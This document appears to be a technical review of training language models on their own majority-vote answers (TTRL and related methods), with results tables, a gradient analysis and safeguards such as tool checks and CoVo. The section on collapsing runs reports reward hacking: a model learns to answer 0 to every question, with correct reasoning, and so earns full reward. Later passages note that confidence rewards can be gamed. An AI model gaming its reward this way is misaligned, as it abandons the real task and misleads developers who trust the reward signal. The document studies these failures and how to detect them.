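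*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects early results that compare this reward with one based on an answer key. The second study in the table is *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Study | Model | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
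| Zuo | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| Zuo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.3 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| Shafayat | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 78.5 | 78 |
| Shafayat | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Shafayat | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 43.0 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Shafayat | Qwen3-14B | 52 | 71 | 86.5 |

The rows for Zuo and colleagues average three sets of maths problems. The comparison favours majority votes, because TTRL trained on the test questions while the comparison models trained on other problems. Shafayat and colleagues tested on MATH-500 and trained on separate problems in both cases. The MATH-500 values are approximate because Wilson and colleagues read them off a chart. Training on votes recovered nearly all of the gain for two of the four models, but only about half of it for Qwen3-14B.

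### How a majority reinforces itself

If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the chance that at least two of three samples are right is $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the chance is 0.352. Voting increases the share of whichever answer the model already gives more often. Training on the majority answer makes the model give it even more often, so the next vote is more one-sided.

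The table shows an idealised version of this feedback, in which each round of training makes the model's success rate equal to the probability that the previous majority vote was right. Real training changes the success rate much less in each step.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer leads | 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
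| Wrong answer leads | 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 3% |

More samples per vote speed this up. With 15 instead of three, the first vote would be right 79% of the time in the upper row and 21% in the lower one. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as no wrong answer is more common.

The effect on average accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If the model starts with 60% accuracy on half the questions and 40% on the other half, average accuracy stays at 50% while its answers become almost perfectly consistent. If 70% of the questions start at 60% and the rest at 40%, average accuracy rises from 54% towards 70%. That limit is the share of questions on which the right answer was the most common at the start, so it is also what a majority vote over very many samples would have scored before training. On this account, training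 can make a single answer as accurate as that vote, but no more accurate. A user who then measures agreement will see nearly unanimous samples on both kinds of question, even though the model now consistently gets one kind wrong.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the problem as a proposition. Let $y^*$ be the answer that the model gives with the highest probability to a question $x$. If a response earns 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise, then as training proceeds

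$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \to 1$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for an answer. This holds whether or not $y^*$ is correct. The proposition is a statement about the long run, and a vote over a few samples can still go against the model's favourite by luck. The training objective also usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which keeps the probability somewhat below 1 if it is strong enough. More importantly, the proposition considers one question at a time, while real training updates the model on many questions at once.

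### Runs that collapse

Shafayat and colleagues also found that accuracy could rise at first and then collapse with longer training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions with a vote over 16 samples. Its test scores improved, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

By step 846, the model had learned to answer 0. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 g in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel that friction slows down. The model's reasoning contained the right formula, but its final answer was again 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0.

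Zhang and colleagues had used this shortcut as a hypothetical example a year earlier. It earns a high reward because the vote compares only final answers. A model that solves a problem in 60% of its samples earns an average reward of about 0.6, while one that always answers 0 earns 1. Once all samples agree, the advantages are 0, so the vote provides no training signal to reverse the change.

A developer without labels would see only the rising reward. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 maths competition, and compared training on majority votes with training on true labels. With votes, the share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster than with labels and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off around step 125. This failure is milder than answering 0 to everything, but in both cases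 the warning sign is that agreement rises without a matching gain in accuracy. Detecting it requires at least a small set of questions with known answers.

A wrong answer is also more likely to win the vote on hard questions, because the model gets them right less often. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that even after TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 47.0% of the hardest problems in MATH-500, compared with 95.0% of the easiest.

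How well this training works depends largely on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments with majority votes, the only model that improved was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at maths while its reward increased.

Rahman and colleagues link such failures to unfaithful reasoning, meaning steps that don't support the final answer. When they trained models on just eight maths problems with true labels, Llama reached the maximum reward sooner than the Qwen models but improved less on new problems. Llama's reasoning also supported its correct answers much less often, according to a language model used as a judge. Llama's responses were more diverse than Qwen's, so lack of variety was not the cause.

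To test this explanation, the researchers prepared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B in different ways before the reinforcement learning. Training on majority votes worked, with modest gains, after fine-tuning on 43,500 maths problems with full reasoning, but not after fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems. The gains were largest when the model was also trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning. These results support the role of reasoning, but fine-tuning on long solutions changes more than faithfulness, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

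### Why wrong votes can still help

After TTRL training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the majority vote it started with. Before training, a vote over 64 samples got 66.4% of MATH-500 right. Afterwards, the vote got 85.2% right, and single answers were more accurate on average than the original vote. This would be impossible if each question only reinforced its own majority answer.

Wilson and colleagues found something similar on problems the model had not trained on. They trained Qwen3-4B on majority votes for 20 steps, with 256 questions per step and 16 samples per question, and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). Some answers change by chance, so they also compared two sets of 32 samples from the trained model. Of the 55 wrong majorities in one set, 4 (7.3%) were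 right in the other. Wrong majorities therefore became right almost three times as often after training as they did with resampling alone. Of the 68 majorities that were right before training, three became wrong. The counts are small, but chance would not easily explain the difference.

They attribute this to batching, in which the program adds up the parameter changes computed from all the questions and applies the sum to the model as one update. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. In the first training batch, 76 of the questions that the model sometimes got right had a wrong majority answer. For 82% of them, the full update still made the right answer more likely, according to a linear approximation.

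Whether wrong labels do harm then depends on how they add up. If the errors push the parameters in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions, like the distance covered in a random walk. The correct part of the signal has a common direction, so it grows in proportion to the number of questions and eventually dominates. Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority votes into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it:

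$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The coefficient $\beta$ only changes the size of the step, while $E_\perp$ changes its direction. The length of $E_\perp$ relative to the true-label update, $R_\perp$, follows from

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

$B$ is the number of questions and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong label. The typical length of one question's contribution is $s_e$ for the errors and $s_g$ for the true-label updates. The average alignment between different questions' contributions is $\rho_e$ for the errors and $\rho_g$ for the true-label updates. Alignment is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

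For example, suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$, and $\rho_g = 0.02$, which is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority. The table shows $R_\perp$ when the errors point in unrelated directions and when they are as closely aligned as the true-label updates.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Aligned errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
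|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors, however many labels are wrong. Aligned errors can't fall below 0.30 here, whatever the batch size.

To find out which case applies, the researchers computed the update that each response would cause and combined these updates under different rewards. They compared the directions of the combined updates by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, and estimated its value for an unlimited number of questions. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the cosine between the updates from votes and from true labels was 1 within the margin of error. The table shows the results for several rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B.

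| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Separately trained reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Length of the response | not applicable | −0.42 |

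The estimates can exceed 1 by chance. Flipping a fifth of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged. Flipping the same share, but only for the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, nearly destroyed it, because these errors all favour shorter responses.

The comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 samples earned the same reward under the answer key, since the true-label update is then 0. For Qwen3-4B, this excluded 92 of 256 questions, apparently ones that no sample got right. Training on the majority answer can still push the model towards a wrong answer on these questions. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the estimated cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but $R_\perp$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75. A single update can therefore contain much more error than in the main results, even if the errors cancel over many questions.

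Rahman and colleagues' tests with wrong labels also suggest that training can tolerate many mistakes. They replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer, so the errors resembled those of a vote. On maths and science, the Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama on the same subjects and a Qwen model on graph puzzles got worse when half or more were wrong.

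In those tests, the labels were fixed in advance, so the model couldn't increase its reward by changing them. Majority votes lack this protection because they change as the model changes. Freezing the votes would restore it, but could make training less effective. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, labels from the untrained model were almost as accurate as current votes (33% against 35%), but at step 20 they delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for current votes.

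### What true labels still add

The final models differ even when each update points in nearly the right direction. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| | Gain in single answers | Gain in a vote of 64 | Final accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on votes | 23.7 points | 2.6 points | 77.2% |
| Trained on true labels | 26.2 points | 9.9 points | 84.5% |

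Training on majority votes achieved 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. The question-by-question account therefore explains most of what happened in this run. The model mainly learned to give on its first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Shared updates explain the smaller improvement in the vote.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, although the comparison was too noisy to rule out a small benefit. The errors may add up over time. Across nine training steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-label updates. The errors therefore have a weak common direction and accumulate slightly faster than a random walk. Nine steps are too few to show how much they would build up over hundreds.

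Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where many questions share the same error, as in subjects with widespread misconceptions or when training returns to the same questions until errors accumulate. They recommend recomputing the votes with the current model and using fresh, varied questions. TTRL recomputes the votes but reuses the same questions. In Liao and colleagues' version, the model goes through the 30 AIME problems 80 times.

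Qwen2.5-3B's collapse into answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of a shared error, so it is consistent with the theory. But the theory doesn't predict when training will lead a model to such a shortcut, and the experiment was too short to show this. Its runs lasted 26 steps, whereas Qwen2.5-3B collapsed after more than 500. The experiment also used only one model, from a family that can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Wrong votes are probably a minor concern in a short run on varied maths problems, but a long run needs labelled questions to show when to stop.

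### Safeguards

Several methods try to make self-made labels more reliable. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises low agreement, since a narrow lead is weak evidence that an answer is right. DistriTTRL, by Yang and colleagues, also guards against excessive agreement. It reduces the weight of questions with very few different answers, because near-unanimity may mean that the model has learned to agree with itself. With 32 samples per question, this affects questions with three or fewer different answers. The reduced weight depends exponentially on the number of answers, so a question with two answers has almost no influence if another in the batch has ten. This slows a collapse, but it also discards easy questions that the model gets right.

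DistriTTRL also changes the vote. It uses token probabilities to separate confident from less confident responses, removes the less confident group's most common answer from the candidates, and then takes the vote among the remaining confident responses. To separate the groups, it also uses responses from earlier training steps, after correcting for the general rise in confidence during training.

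CoVo, from Zhang and colleagues, scores the reasoning instead of counting final answers. After each step of a response, it measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer. A response gets a higher reward if its final answer is the most probable one at most steps, and if no other answer becomes the most probable late in the reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, the final answer was the most probable one at 82% of the steps in correct responses and at 24% in incorrect ones. A correct chain of reasoning that suddenly ends in 0 should score badly on this measure, unless training has also made 0 the most probable answer throughout.

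Liao and colleagues have a second language model turn each response into a short Python program, run it and compare the result with the response's answer. A match gives the response five votes instead of one. Suppose ten responses give the answer B and six give C. If one B response and three C responses pass the check, B gets $9 + 5 = 14$ votes and C gets $3 + 15 = 18$, so C becomes the label. Counting only the responses that passed worked less well than this weighting, probably because the checks are unreliable.

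The next table compares percentages of correct answers. These are averages over several tests, except for CoVo, whose figures are for MATH-500.

| Method | Model | Plain vote | With safeguard | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool checks | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9 | 48.8 | not reported |
| DistriTTRL | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 53.8 | 78.7 |
| CoVo | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.8 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| RESTRAIN | Qwen3-4B | not reported | 51.0 | 51.4 |

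These numbers come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. CoVo beat the plain vote by two problems out of 500. DistriTTRL gained about two points and remained 25 points behind training on true labels, but that gap is exaggerated because the true-label model was trained on the answers to the test questions. RESTRAIN, which started from 38.0%, came close to the result of training on the answer key across six tests. On the four maths tests alone, it achieved only about 80% of the gain from answer-key training.

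Tool checks have the clearest evidence of an improvement over plain votes. They raised accuracy for all five models that Liao and colleagues tested, on all three sets of maths problems. The largest relative gain was 31.6%, from 15.8% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain of five percentage points equals one and a half problems. The method also needs fewer samples, since 16 checked responses gave better results on AIME than 64 unchecked ones.

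The benefit depends on a competent checker and on problems that a short program can solve. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote the programs, average accuracy fell from 15.7% to 14.3%. Some of its programs printed the answer they were supposed to check. Letting the model being trained run programs itself also gave worse results than plain TTRL, apparently because mistakes in using the tool got mixed up with mistakes in reasoning.

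ConsistRM applies self-training to reward models, which score other models' responses, and relies on agreement between a reward model's judgements at different points in training. This could reveal a judgement that changes suddenly, but a mistake the model has made from the start would look as stable as a correct judgement.

None of these safeguards uses a stated confidence. RESTRAIN and ConsistRM rely on agreement, while DistriTTRL and CoVo use token probabilities. The closest to self-assessment is a version of the tool check that replaces the tool with a language model, the same size as the one in training, that judges each response. This version raised accuracy on AIME from 15.8% to 18.3%, half the gain achieved with the tool.

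Rewarding confidence directly is riskier than using it to adjust a vote. Rahman and colleagues tested a reward called self-certainty, which is higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. Performance collapsed in every setting, including the one where majority votes had remained stable. A reward for stated confidence could fail similarly, because a model can increase its reward by writing a higher number.
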